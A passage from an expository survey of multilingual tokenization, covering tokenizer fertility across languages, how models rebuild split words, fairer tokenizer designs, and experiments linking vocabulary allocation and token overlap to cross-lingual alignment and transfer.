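| Thai | Gemma 3 | 0.37 | character | Gubler |

The tokenizers of GPT-5 and gpt-oss split ordinary text identically, so the two English values differ only because the texts and counting methods differ. Differences of less than a tenth between the two sources therefore mean little. The Chinese and Thai values are not comparable with the others, because neither language puts spaces between words and Gubler counted characters instead.

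Fertility depends on the tokenizer as well as the language. Amharic needs almost three times as many tokens with GPT-5's tokenizer as with Gemma 4's. Ukrainian court documents take 2.43 tokens per word on Llama 4 and 3.90 on Qwen 3, according to *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026). Models that share a tokenizer have the same fertility. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) lists Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus as one such group.

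### What raises fertility

When a tokenizer's training corpus is mostly English, few vocabulary entries are left to divide among other languages. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32,000 entries. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that Mistral uses 34.9% fewer tokens than LLaMA for Telugu and 25.0% fewer for Korean, but 3.9% to 9.3% more for German, French, Spanish and Russian.

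A larger vocabulary mainly helps the languages that receive the new entries. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to about 200,000. The average fertility of Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 times that of English to 3.24 times. Somide found that the ratio for African languages in the Latin alphabet fell only from 2.22 to 2.00.

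Word formation also affects fertility. Zulu and Hausa both use the Latin alphabet, but Zulu puts into one word what other languages spread over several. *Ngiyakuthanda*, for instance, means "I love you". Few such words are frequent enough to get their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Swahili is related to Zulu but has much lower fertility, which Somide attributes to simpler word structure. Swahili also has a lot of text online, so structure may not be the only reason.

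Fertility, the number of tokens per word, exaggerates the disadvantage of languages like Zulu, whose long words carry more meaning. Somide divides Zulu's fertility by that of English and interprets the result, 2.26, as the ratio of tokens needed to express the same meaning. This would be right only if translations had equal numbers of words. If 20 English words become 13 in Zulu, the token counts are about 24 and 36, a ratio of 1.5. Tokens per translated sentence are a better measure for this purpose.

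Scripts whose characters take several bytes start at a disadvantage. A Telugu character takes three bytes, so a ten-character word begins as 30 bytes, compared with 10 for an English word of the same length. Byte-pair encoding needs two merges to turn one Telugu character into a single token. Some tokenizers start from characters instead and fall back on bytes for any character missing from their vocabulary. These single-byte tokens make up 90% of the tokens in Telugu text for LLaMA 7B and 58% for Mistral 7B.

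More bytes per character do not always mean more bytes per sentence. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) reports that Arabic takes 1.6 times as many bytes as English for the same content, but Chinese takes slightly fewer (0.925 times), because one Chinese character replaces several letters. The number of vocabulary entries for a script can also matter more for fertility than its bytes per character. N'Ko has higher fertility than Ethiopic, even though N'Ko characters take two bytes and Ethiopic characters take three, because tokenizers have hardly any entries for N'Ko.

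In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) compared how Qwen3's tokenizer splits translations of the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, an Indian language, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. A Qwen token covers nearly five characters of English on average, so Odia needs roughly two tokens per character. A language's script predicted the number of tokens better than the amount of available text did. Hindi has plenty of text but needs over four times as many tokens as English, far more than many Latin-script languages with less text. The tokenizer also splits Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, more finely than Māori and Amharic, which it does not support.

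### Equal tokens, unequal text

Developers usually measure training data in tokens, so fertility affects how much text a given number of tokens represents. One billion tokens contain about 769 million words at 1.3 tokens per word, but only 250 million at 4 tokens per word. Two languages with equal token shares can therefore differ threefold in the number of words the model trains on, though the difference in content is smaller if words in the higher-fertility language are longer and carry more meaning.

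Because fertility differs between languages, a training mixture with equal tokens per language can contain more words of one language than another. In the balanced mixture of Harrasse and colleagues, each language had about 710 million tokens. At the fertilities they measured, that is 464 million words of English but only 360 million of Arabic.

The bias is reversed when a corpus starts out as a fixed collection of text. If a language with a fertility of 4 makes up 1% of the words, and the rest of the corpus has a fertility of 1.3, the language makes up 3% of the tokens. This makes published shares hard to compare, because Llama 2's are shares of documents and MrBERT's are shares of tokens. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) survey such distortions in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and recommend sampling training text by bytes, morphemes or information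 instead of tokens. Sampling by bytes would still favour Chinese over Arabic, given the differences von Rad and colleagues measured.

### Rebuilding words from fragments

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to combine the pieces of the French word *contraire* before its features for "opposite" could become active. A fragment often has no meaning of its own. The last fragment's vector is the first that can represent the whole word, once attention has brought it information about the earlier fragments.

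Researchers call this process detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work from 2022. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) used words that a tokenizer had split into several tokens to establish that detokenization is a core process in language models.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B rebuilds split words. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, split them artificially, and compared the vector of the last fragment with that of the whole word in layer 30 (of 32, numbered from 0). A cosine close to 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The model's most likely next token after the split word matched the one after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest cosines, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

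To find out what attention contributes, they compared words that end in the same fragment. The model rebuilds *poor* well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds *error* badly from "err" and "or". Copying layer 1's attention output from a successful word into a failing one closed 53% of the gap between their representations. The same step closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is largely specific to rebuilding words.

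They then compared words with the same first fragment, such as *folder* and *food*, which both start with "fo". Copying the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, because attention transmits nearly the same information in both cases, while copying the output of layer 1's multilayer perceptron closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the first fragment to the last, and the multilayer perceptron combines it with information about the last fragment.

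Models need more layers to rebuild a word that is split into more fragments. Going from two fragments to three adds about three layers, and each further fragment adds less than one. Across twelve models, rebuilding a word took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. All of the words were English, and the model had already learned each of them as a single token. A word that the tokenizer always splits has no whole-word vector for comparison, so the method cannot measure how well a model rebuilds most words in Odia or Amharic.

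Mehta and colleagues got around this with a method that works in any language. They copied a fragment's vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out the full word. They found that Qwen3 gradually rebuilt words in several languages, from English to Gujarati. In a typical example, the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could write "Lay" from the vector at "ay" after the first layer, and the whole name from the vector at "la" after the fifth. The process therefore isn't limited to English, though these tests show only that a word can be recovered from a vector, not that its meaning is intact.

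### Arabic under a balanced tokenizer

Harrasse and colleagues classed 89% of their tokenizer's Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of its English fragments. Arabic also scored lower on how well token boundaries match the boundaries between meaningful parts of words, at 0.10 compared with 0.42 for English. The tokenizer splits English *reading* into "read" and "ing", but it splits Arabic *al-radar* ("the radar") into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", which separates neither the article nor the noun.

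Because the tokenizer splits Arabic words into pieces, much of the computation in layers 0 to 3 of the twelve-layer models goes toward reassembling them. When a word is a single token, the first layer can sometimes link it to its equivalents in other languages. Arabic still reaches the shared features in the middle layers, so fragmentation delays access to the shared space but doesn't prevent it.

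Those features often activate more weakly, however. Harrasse and colleagues prompted the balanced model with the equivalent of "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in five languages, and only the Arabic version failed. Strengthening a group of features that promote words for sports restored the right answer. They also measured how strongly the token vectors point towards the feature groups a task needs. This link was weaker for languages that the tokenizer fragments more (correlation −0.82).

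This correlation is less informative than it looks. The team measured it from the token vectors, before any layer had combined the fragments. At that stage, a fragment like "ad" should hardly point towards a concept, even if the model later rebuilds the word perfectly. The sports example shows that weak activation caused the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that fragmentation caused the weak activation, because the experiment had only one tokenizer and Arabic also had fewer words of training text than English.

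The boundary score may not measure what affects the model's performance either. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, Llama 2 rebuilt *advanced* well from "ad" and "vanced" but badly from "advance" and "d", although the second split follows the word's structure. After the second split, it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently processing the "d" as the start of a new word. Two splits with the same fertility can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and the split a linguist would prefer isn't always easier for the model.

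The four layers that Arabic takes up are also a larger fraction of a small model than of a large one. These small models learn a separate vector for each position, and Busigin and Pinter found that rebuilding was slowest with this design. Larger models with rotary position embeddings have more layers and probably need a smaller fraction of them for rebuilding.

### More even tokenizers

One remedy changes how the tokenizer chooses its merges. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) starts from bytes as usual, but before each merge it encodes a small set of parallel sentences with the merges chosen so far. If the sentences take 40,000 tokens in English, 70,000 in Arabic and 90,000 in Hindi, the next merge is the most frequent pair in the Hindi training text. The program applies that merge to all languages and repeats the comparison. The merges keep coming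 from Hindi text until another language needs more tokens. This changes only how the vocabulary is built, so the finished tokenizer splits text in the ordinary way.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the method reduced the Gini coefficient across 30 languages from 0.064 to 0.007. This coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. Average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08, so the method redistributes tokens between languages and hardly changes their total. Both averages are high partly because any text between two spaces was counted as a word, which in Chinese or Thai can be a whole sentence.

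Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each to see how this affects a model. They used a compromise version of the method that makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way. Average accuracy on twelve sets of tests was higher than with an ordinary tokenizer in 14 languages, lower in 6 and the same in 2. Most differences were smaller than the margin of error. They conclude that making the tokenizer fairer does not systematically reduce accuracy, which seems right, but the results hardly rule out a benefit. Several scores were so close to guessing that a real improvement would be hard to detect. For example, accuracy in Bengali was 24.95% with the ordinary tokenizer, where guessing gives 25%.

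A tokenizer can also lower fertility for many languages without raising it for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer, trained on about 200 languages, that can merge several words into one token. Its vocabulary is the same size as that of GPT-4o's tokenizer, but it needs fewer tokens in 161 of 204 languages, including English. Its developers have not yet trained a model with it, so its effect on quality is unknown.

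Developers can add tokens to an existing model's vocabulary. FragMend, a method by Mehta and colleagues, adds words and parts of words that the model already rebuilds internally, and derives each new token's vector from the layer where the word or part first appears complete. Further training then adjusts only the token vectors. In Burmese, this made the encoding up to three times as efficient, with a small loss of accuracy compared with an earlier method that adds only whole words. Accuracy fell consistently in Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho, which Qwen3 does not officially support, probably because the model had learned too little of these languages to rebuild their words well.

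### Is fertility a cause or a symptom?

A language with little text usually gets few vocabulary entries and little training, so high fertility could accompany poor performance without causing it. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.039) between fertility relative to English and GPT-4o's accuracy. Wolof and Swahili have almost the same fertility, but GPT-4o averages 37.0% in Wolof and 74.4% in Swahili. Amharic has by far the highest fertility, but its accuracy falls between the two at 59.3%. Somide concludes that the amount of training text determines accuracy and that fertility mainly affects cost.

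The examples show that low fertility is not enough for good performance. The correlation is weak evidence either way, because with 15 languages the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The study also did not measure the amount of training text, which OpenAI has not published. If Amharic has more training text than Wolof, that difference could hide real harm to performance from fragmentation.

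Shani and colleagues argue that complex words cause trouble largely because of how tokenizers split them, not because languages with rich word formation are inherently harder to learn. In the studies they review, gaps between languages tend to shrink when researchers equalise segmentation, encoding and the amount of text, and the type of word structure no longer reliably predicts performance. If so, the tokenizer is part of the cause, and high fertility is not just a by-product of a language being hard to learn.

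Changing the tokenizer while keeping the language and data the same is a more direct test. The parity-aware models showed no clear gain in accuracy, which suggests that models can handle moderate fragmentation. But von Rad and colleagues, whose pretraining runs vary only the tokenizer, found that better allocation let a model process 20% to 48% more text with the same number of tokens, and that its predictions were still better when the amount of text was equal. Fertility can therefore be a sign of scarce data, but it also has its own effect on the model, beyond changing how much text the model processes.

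Fragmentation probably does less harm when the model has more text to learn from. When Harrasse and colleagues trained their model further on Arabic or German, its early layers became better at assembling words, although the tokenizer had not changed. Chinese was an exception, with less assembly after further training. If more text does help, high fertility and scarce text would compound each other in a language like Odia, because the model has more fragments to combine and fewer examples to learn from.

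## Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Von Rad and colleagues changed only the tokenizer, keeping the languages and corpora the same, to separate its effect from that of scarce text. They trained 39 models, 23 on one language and 16 on two, each with about 1.1 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each two-language model was trained on English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese), with equal numbers of tokens from each. All the text passed through the same quality filter.

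Each tokenizer had 65,536 vocabulary entries, so all the models had the same number of parameters. The tokenizers were trained on text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. The 419-language tokenizer follows the design of one from *ATLAS*, a study of transfer by Longpre and colleagues (2026). Its training text was sampled almost equally across languages, which leaves few entries for any of the five that the models use. The five-language tokenizer was trained on samples with roughly equal content in each of those five. In the two-language condition, the whole vocabulary was used for English and its partner language, so each pair needed a separate tokenizer.

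### Alignment in earlier layers

The team measured alignment with MEXA, the fraction of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence. Alignment in layers 0 to 8 was much higher with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, while in layers 9 to 15 it was high with both. The difference in layers 0 to 8 appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted until training ended at 30 billion.

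High alignment also began earlier in the network when the tokenizer covered fewer languages. For English and German, the first layer with a MEXA score of at least 0.90 was layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, layer 12 with 20 languages, layer 11 with five and layer 10 with two.

This explains how earlier research could miss the effect. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, found that vocabulary allocation made no difference to matching translated sentences, but they looked only at the output layer. By that point, a model has had many layers to compensate for poor tokenization and is already turning shared meanings back into the words of one language.

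The early layers probably align sooner because they have fewer words to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter found that rebuilding a word takes about three more layers when it is split into three fragments instead of two, so a tokenizer that avoids the third fragment could save several layers. Von Rad and colleagues have some evidence for this from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to show the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When they asked for the capital of France in each partner language, the right answer emerged earlier with the five-language tokenizer. In larger tests of translation and factual recall, the models generally reached their final answer 0.2 to 2 layers sooner.

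The logit lens also avoids a problem with MEXA, which averages the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, including fragments that come before a word is complete. Fewer fragments could make that average cleaner even if the model didn't rebuild words any sooner. The logit lens reads the vector at a single position, so a cleaner average can't explain its results.

Vocabulary overlap does not fully explain the rise in alignment. Retraining a tokenizer also changes how many tokens German and French share with English, which might raise alignment by itself. But alignment also rose for Arabic, which shares hardly any tokens with English under any of the tokenizers.

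Chinese departed from the trend. Its alignment with English fell when the tokenizer was reduced from five languages to two, even though Chinese then had a larger share of the vocabulary. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese. Once those characters have entries, further entries go to strings of several characters, which may help less than the new word parts that an alphabetic language gains. French didn't follow the trend exactly either, as its alignment changed little between 20 languages and five.

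### Shared neurons for facts

A model can align two languages closely and still store the same fact in different places for each. To test for this, von Rad and colleagues selected facts that a model answered correctly in both of its languages, 461 to 697 per model. They left out facts whose answers are spelled the same in both, such as "Paris". For each fact in each language, they identified the 100 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons that contributed most to the right answer. They used integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's contribution by raising its activity step by step from zero to its actual value and adding up the effects on the answer.

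They then set neurons to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Suppose the question is in German. Removing the neurons found with the German question causes a drop d_own, and removing those found with the English question causes a drop d_cross. Some of this damage has nothing to do with the particular fact, because many neurons support factual recall in general. The researchers therefore repeated both steps with the neurons for a different fact, which gives the baselines b_own and b_cross. The causal ablation transfer rate is

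CTR = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

Suppose, for illustration, that the German neurons lower the log-probability by 8, the English ones lower it by 6.5, and neurons for another fact, German or English, lower it by 5. The rate is then (6.5 − 5)/(8 − 5) = 0.5, so the English neurons do half as much fact-specific damage as the German ones. A rate of 0 would mean that the two languages share no neurons specific to the fact. Subtracting the baseline is essential because even neurons for the wrong fact lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7 (in natural logarithms), while 100 random neurons lowered it by less than 0.02.

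The rate for French rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language tokenizers. It rose from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German, and showed little systematic change for Chinese. German and French had higher rates than Arabic and Chinese throughout. Even at the highest rates, shared neurons leave much of the fact-specific damage unexplained, so the languages store these facts only partly in common.

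For German, the ratio rose because its denominator shrank. Better allocation reduced the damage from both sets of neurons, but reduced it more for the German set, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that the English neurons became more important for German answers. A simpler measure still supports the general finding. After subtracting the overlap expected for unrelated facts, the two languages' sets of neurons overlapped more with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one, by 0.025 for German, 0.031 for French, 0.047 for Arabic and 0.001 for Chinese. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

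### Better tokenizers also make better models

The models with better tokenizers were also better language models, and alignment might have risen for that reason alone. Von Rad and colleagues measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. Lower values are better, and they can be compared across tokenizers because they don't depend on the number of tokens. At equal numbers of training tokens, the five-language tokenizer lowered bits per byte by 0.021 for English and 0.034 for Arabic. At equal amounts of text, the reductions were still 0.017 and 0.028. Accuracy on seven sets of test questions also rose by 2.3 points in English and 5.2 in German.

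To separate the effect of allocation from that of quality, the team fitted a linear regression to data from 80 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. The regression predicts alignment from the logarithm of a language's vocabulary allocation and a measure of quality, with a separate baseline for each language pair. Controlling for quality lowered the coefficient for allocation from 0.33 to between 0.24 and 0.26, whether quality was measured by bits per byte or by accuracy on factual questions, so about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained. For the causal ablation transfer rate, the coefficient fell from 0.116 to between 0.055 and 0.077, so roughly half to two thirds remained.

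All the confidence intervals excluded zero, but they are probably too narrow, because the 80 checkpoints come from only 16 training runs and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The researchers reasonably call the analysis a robustness check, not a proof. The analysis makes it unlikely that alignment rose only because the models were better.

### No clear effect on transfer

If two languages share more of their representations, training on one might be expected to help the other more. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing each two-language model with a model that used the same tokenizer and had trained on the same number of tokens in the target language alone:

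transfer = (loss of one-language model − loss of two-language model) / loss of one-language model

If a French model has a loss of 0.800 bits per byte, and adding English text lowers it to 0.792, transfer from English to French is 1%. A negative value means that adding the second language raised the loss.

The table shows the average transfer across the four language pairs after about 11 billion tokens in the target language. It also repeats the depth at which English and German became closely aligned.

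| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with MEXA of 0.90, English–German | Transfer from English to partner language | Transfer from partner language to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Alignment improved from row to row, but transfer into the partner language did not. If anything, transfer was highest with the worst tokenizer, though the differences between tokenizers were no larger than chance would produce (F = 1.05, p = 0.42). F compares the variation between tokenizers with the variation that neither the tokenizer nor the language pair explains, so a value near 1 indicates no effect. For transfer into English, F was 3.33 and p was 0.07, which is at most weak evidence that the tokenizer matters.

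The better tokenizers lowered the losses of the one-language and two-language models by about the same proportion, so the benefit of adding the other language stayed the same. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report a similar result in models that represent text without generating it.

This null result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The 95% confidence interval around each tokenizer's deviation from the average extends almost half a percentage point in each direction, and average transfer into the partner language was only −0.55%. The measure is also a net figure. A second language supplies useful text but competes for the model's parameters, so a change in one of these effects could be hidden by an offsetting change in the other.

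Differences between languages were more consistent. With every tokenizer, French gained most from added English text, German gained or lost little, and Arabic and Chinese did worse with it than without it. Transfer was therefore always higher for the two languages that share a script with English. Poor vocabulary allocation for Arabic and Chinese can't explain the gap, because it remained when each shared a tokenizer only with English.

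The four pairs can't show whether script itself is the reason, because German and French are related to English and Arabic and Chinese are not, so ancestry or grammar could also explain the difference. Von Rad and colleagues also trained only one model per configuration, with a single random seed, at one size and on at most 30 billion tokens, far fewer than Apertus was trained on. Every pair included English. But the rise in early alignment recurred in separately trained models for several languages, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

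### Languages with little text

All five languages have plenty of text, so the study doesn't show what better vocabulary allocation would do for languages with little text, such as Odia or Amharic. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, covered more languages but measured loss, not representations. They trained 123 models using 54 tokenizers, most of them with 1.27 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model had the same training mixture of 31 languages.

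Tokenizer choice mattered most for languages with a small share of that mixture. The rank correlation between a language's share and how much its loss varied across tokenizers was −0.52. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text raised the loss on that language in all 31 cases. The increase was largest for Chinese, which fits von Rad and colleagues' explanation of their Chinese results. They argue that leaving basic characters out of the vocabulary hurts performance, but that adding longer strings once those characters are included helps little.

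However, giving the smaller languages more of the tokenizer's training text did not help them. Meister and colleagues raised these languages to equal shares in five tokenizers, and the average loss of the 15 smallest languages went up in all five cases. They also reversed the usual order, giving the most tokenizer training text to the languages with the least model training text. Tamil received the largest share and had the largest increase in loss, 0.267 bits per byte. The increase was only 0.14 when the models trained on fresh text throughout instead of repeating the same text two or three times.

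Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn good vectors for the added tokens. A new token shortens the tokenized text, but its vector starts out random, and the model needs enough examples to learn what the token means. If so, the alignment gains that von Rad and colleagues found may depend on having enough text to make use of the extra vocabulary. Without measuring alignment inside such models, we can't rule out that it would rise even as loss got worse.

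### Tokens with the same meaning

*Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) measures representations in low-resource languages, but it changes more than how the vocabulary is allocated. The study took English words from an ordinary tokenizer, machine-translated them into 13 languages, including Hausa, Javanese and Amharic, and gave each set of translations the same token ID. The Hausa and Javanese words for "eat" therefore share a token vector. This matched about 61% of each language's vocabulary to other languages. Each language also had its own vector that marked its tokens.

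One model used parallel tokenizers and another used a single ordinary tokenizer, and both were trained on the same Wikipedia text. Each model's last-layer representations were then used to find the translation of each sentence among about 1,000 candidates. The error rate averaged 83.56% with the ordinary tokenizer and 74.08% with the parallel ones, which did better on 66 of 78 language pairs. Average scores on classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech improved much less with the parallel tokenizers, from 62.24 to 63.16.

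Several things could have produced the gain in alignment. Fertility fell from 1.89 to 1.57 tokens per word, the parallel model had the added language vectors, and the two models trained at different learning rates. Some of the gain also exists before training, because translations with the same vector start out aligned.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, isolated the effect of giving translations separate tokens. Like Schäfer and colleagues, they trained models on two copies of English that differ only in their token IDs. They added invented facts to the training text, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy. They estimated how much seeing a fact once in the second copy helped the model answer questions about it in the first, as a percentage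 of the help from seeing it once in the first copy.

With separate tokens, the estimated benefit of exposure in the other copy was indistinguishable from zero, at −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion. The researchers also compared the token vectors of the two copies in the smaller model and in two variants where facts carried over.

| Training of the two English copies | Value of exposure in the other copy | Cosine of matching tokens | CKA | Cosine after a fitted linear mapping |
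|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | −2.6% | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.560 |
| Copies mixed within 60% of documents | 71.8% | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.755 |
| Matching tokens start with the same vector | 78.6% | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

On all these measures, 0 is the score for shuffled tokens. In the first row, the CKA score shows that the two copies have similar layouts, but matching tokens are no closer together than expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in models that had each learned a different language. Here it appears inside a single model, even though that model could have merged the two layouts.

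Gaber and colleagues tested only evenly split mixtures, so their conclusion that separate tokens are a fundamental barrier to sharing knowledge is too strong. In the experiments of Schäfer and colleagues, matching tokens did align to some extent when one copy made up most of the training data. Separate tokens may prevent sharing mainly when neither language has much more data than the other. The comparison also covers only token vectors, so the middle layers may have been more alike.

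Real languages gave similar results. In an evenly split English–Arabic model, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of a native one. To make the two languages use the same tokens, the team then replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent, keeping Arabic grammar and word order. This raised the value to 12.6%, and the same procedure for Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shared tokens without shared meaning did not have this effect. The Arabic value was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when Arabic words were merely spelled in Latin letters.

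The dictionary, which a larger language model had produced, gave the models outside information about translation, but that information was not enough by itself. When the team used a version of the same dictionary to swap words at random within documents but kept the two languages' tokens separate, the value reached only 2.2%.

These experiments suggest why von Rad and colleagues found that splitting words better did not change transfer. A better tokenizer may turn a German word into one token instead of three, but that token still differs from the English one, so the model has to learn the connection either way. The two studies measure transfer differently, though, and their results conflict on one point. Adding Arabic text improved English predictions in the 360-million-parameter model but worsened them in von Rad and colleagues' models, which were larger and trained for longer.

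### Byte-level models

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It processes text as bytes, and the same 256 byte values encode every language, so no language can have too few vocabulary entries. No published study appears to have compared cross-lingual alignment inside a byte-level language model with alignment inside an otherwise identical token-based model.

Existing comparisons mostly measure things other than shared representations. *ByT5* (2021) compares Google's byte-level ByT5 model with its token-based counterpart, mT5, on cross-lingual tasks. ByT5 did better when it had some training examples in every language, but results for the larger models were mixed when those examples were translations. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) examines the internal representations of the same two models for information about word forms. *From Bytes to Ideas*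 (2025) reports that a newer byte-level design, trained mostly on English text, gained about 3 points in Germanic languages and 4 in Romance languages on translated exam questions.

The closest test of alignment is in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* by Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026). They trained small six-layer networks to give translations similar vectors, using 701 sentences per language encoded as either tokens or bytes. They then tested the networks on finding the translations of 204 new sentences. For five languages in the Latin alphabet, the byte networks found the right translation 45% of the time and the token networks 27%. For five languages in Cyrillic, the figures were 47% and 34%. For five languages in five different scripts, the byte networks had almost no advantage, with 15% against 14%.

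These networks are not language models, and they learned alignment directly from paired translations. The results therefore show how easily a network can learn to match languages from bytes, but not whether it would learn this from ordinary training on separate texts. The token networks may also have been at a disadvantage, since a few thousand sentences are too few to train 32,000 token vectors well.

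Given how text is encoded, the drop across scripts is to be expected. Gaber and colleagues suggest that byte-level models might avoid the problem of separate tokens. But in UTF-8, the usual encoding, unaccented Latin letters use only byte values below 128, while every Arabic letter consists of two bytes with values of 128 or above, so English and Arabic texts share little at the byte level except spaces, digits and some punctuation. Using bytes removes the competition for vocabulary entries, but the model would still have to learn that an English word and its Arabic translation mean the same thing.

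## Writing systems and shared vocabulary

With every tokenizer that von Rad and colleagues tried, German and French gained more from added English text than Arabic and Chinese did. An obvious possible explanation is the difference in script, which can affect a language model only through the tokens, because the model receives token numbers rather than letters.

Languages in different scripts share few tokens beyond digits, punctuation and the occasional foreign word. Some scripts also get few vocabulary entries, so the tokenizer splits their text into small pieces. A difference in script can make it harder to recognize the names, borrowed words and words of common origin that two languages share. Hindi and Urdu speakers understand each other, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one. "The book is very good" is *kitaab bahut achchhii hai* in both languages when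 written in Latin letters, but in their usual scripts the tokens don't show that the words are the same.

The same token can represent different words in different languages. For example, *a* is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish.

### Do languages need tokens in common?

Pires et al. (2019) argued that multilingual models benefit from vocabulary shared between languages. In Google's multilingual BERT model, skills learned in one language carried over better to languages that shared more of its vocabulary. K et al. (2020) found that this overlap made very little difference in two-language BERT models. Developers have acted on both views, designing some tokenizers to reduce overlap and others to increase it.

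Reviews of the early studies disagree about what they found. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, list a 2020 study by Dufter and Schütze among those in which token overlap between languages helped. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, cite the same study as evidence that removing overlap does no harm. Limisiewicz and colleagues also point out a weakness in the work of Pires and colleagues, who compared different language pairs under a single tokenizer. Pairs with more tokens in common also tend to be more alike in other ways, so a fair test has to change the overlap while keeping the languages the same.

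Kallini and colleagues did this by renumbering tokens. They split all text with one existing tokenizer, so fertility never changed. In the second language of each pair, they gave a token a new number unless it was on a list of tokens to share. They trained 24 models of 85 million parameters (not counting token vectors), four for each of six languages paired with English. In each set, one model shared every token that occurred in both languages, one shared none, one shared the half whose meanings were closest in the two languages, and one shared the half whose meanings were least close. To measure how close the meanings were, they used the multilingual model XLM-R to compare each token's average vector in English sentences with its average vector in the other language.

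They then tested whether, at layer 6 of their own models, tokens with similar meanings in the two languages had more similar vectors than tokens with different meanings. They found this in every language pair when the models shared all tokens or only the similar half, with a difference of 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations. When the models shared no tokens, the difference fell to between 0.5 and 1.0. When they shared only the dissimilar half, it disappeared for Spanish and German and reversed for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. In those four languages, sharing a number made tokens' vectors more similar even though the tokens meant different things.

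To measure transfer, the team trained each model further in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the model on the same task in the other language, where random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Language paired with English | All overlapping tokens shared | Similar half | Dissimilar half | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
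| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Accuracy in English was between 74.5% and 79.2% in all 24 models, so the models without overlap had learned the task but could hardly apply it in the second language. In those models, accuracy in German fell almost to the level of guessing, even though German is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. With ordinary overlap, Chinese and Arabic did better than Turkish and Swahili, which both use the Latin alphabet, so script was not the reason Turkish and Swahili did worse.

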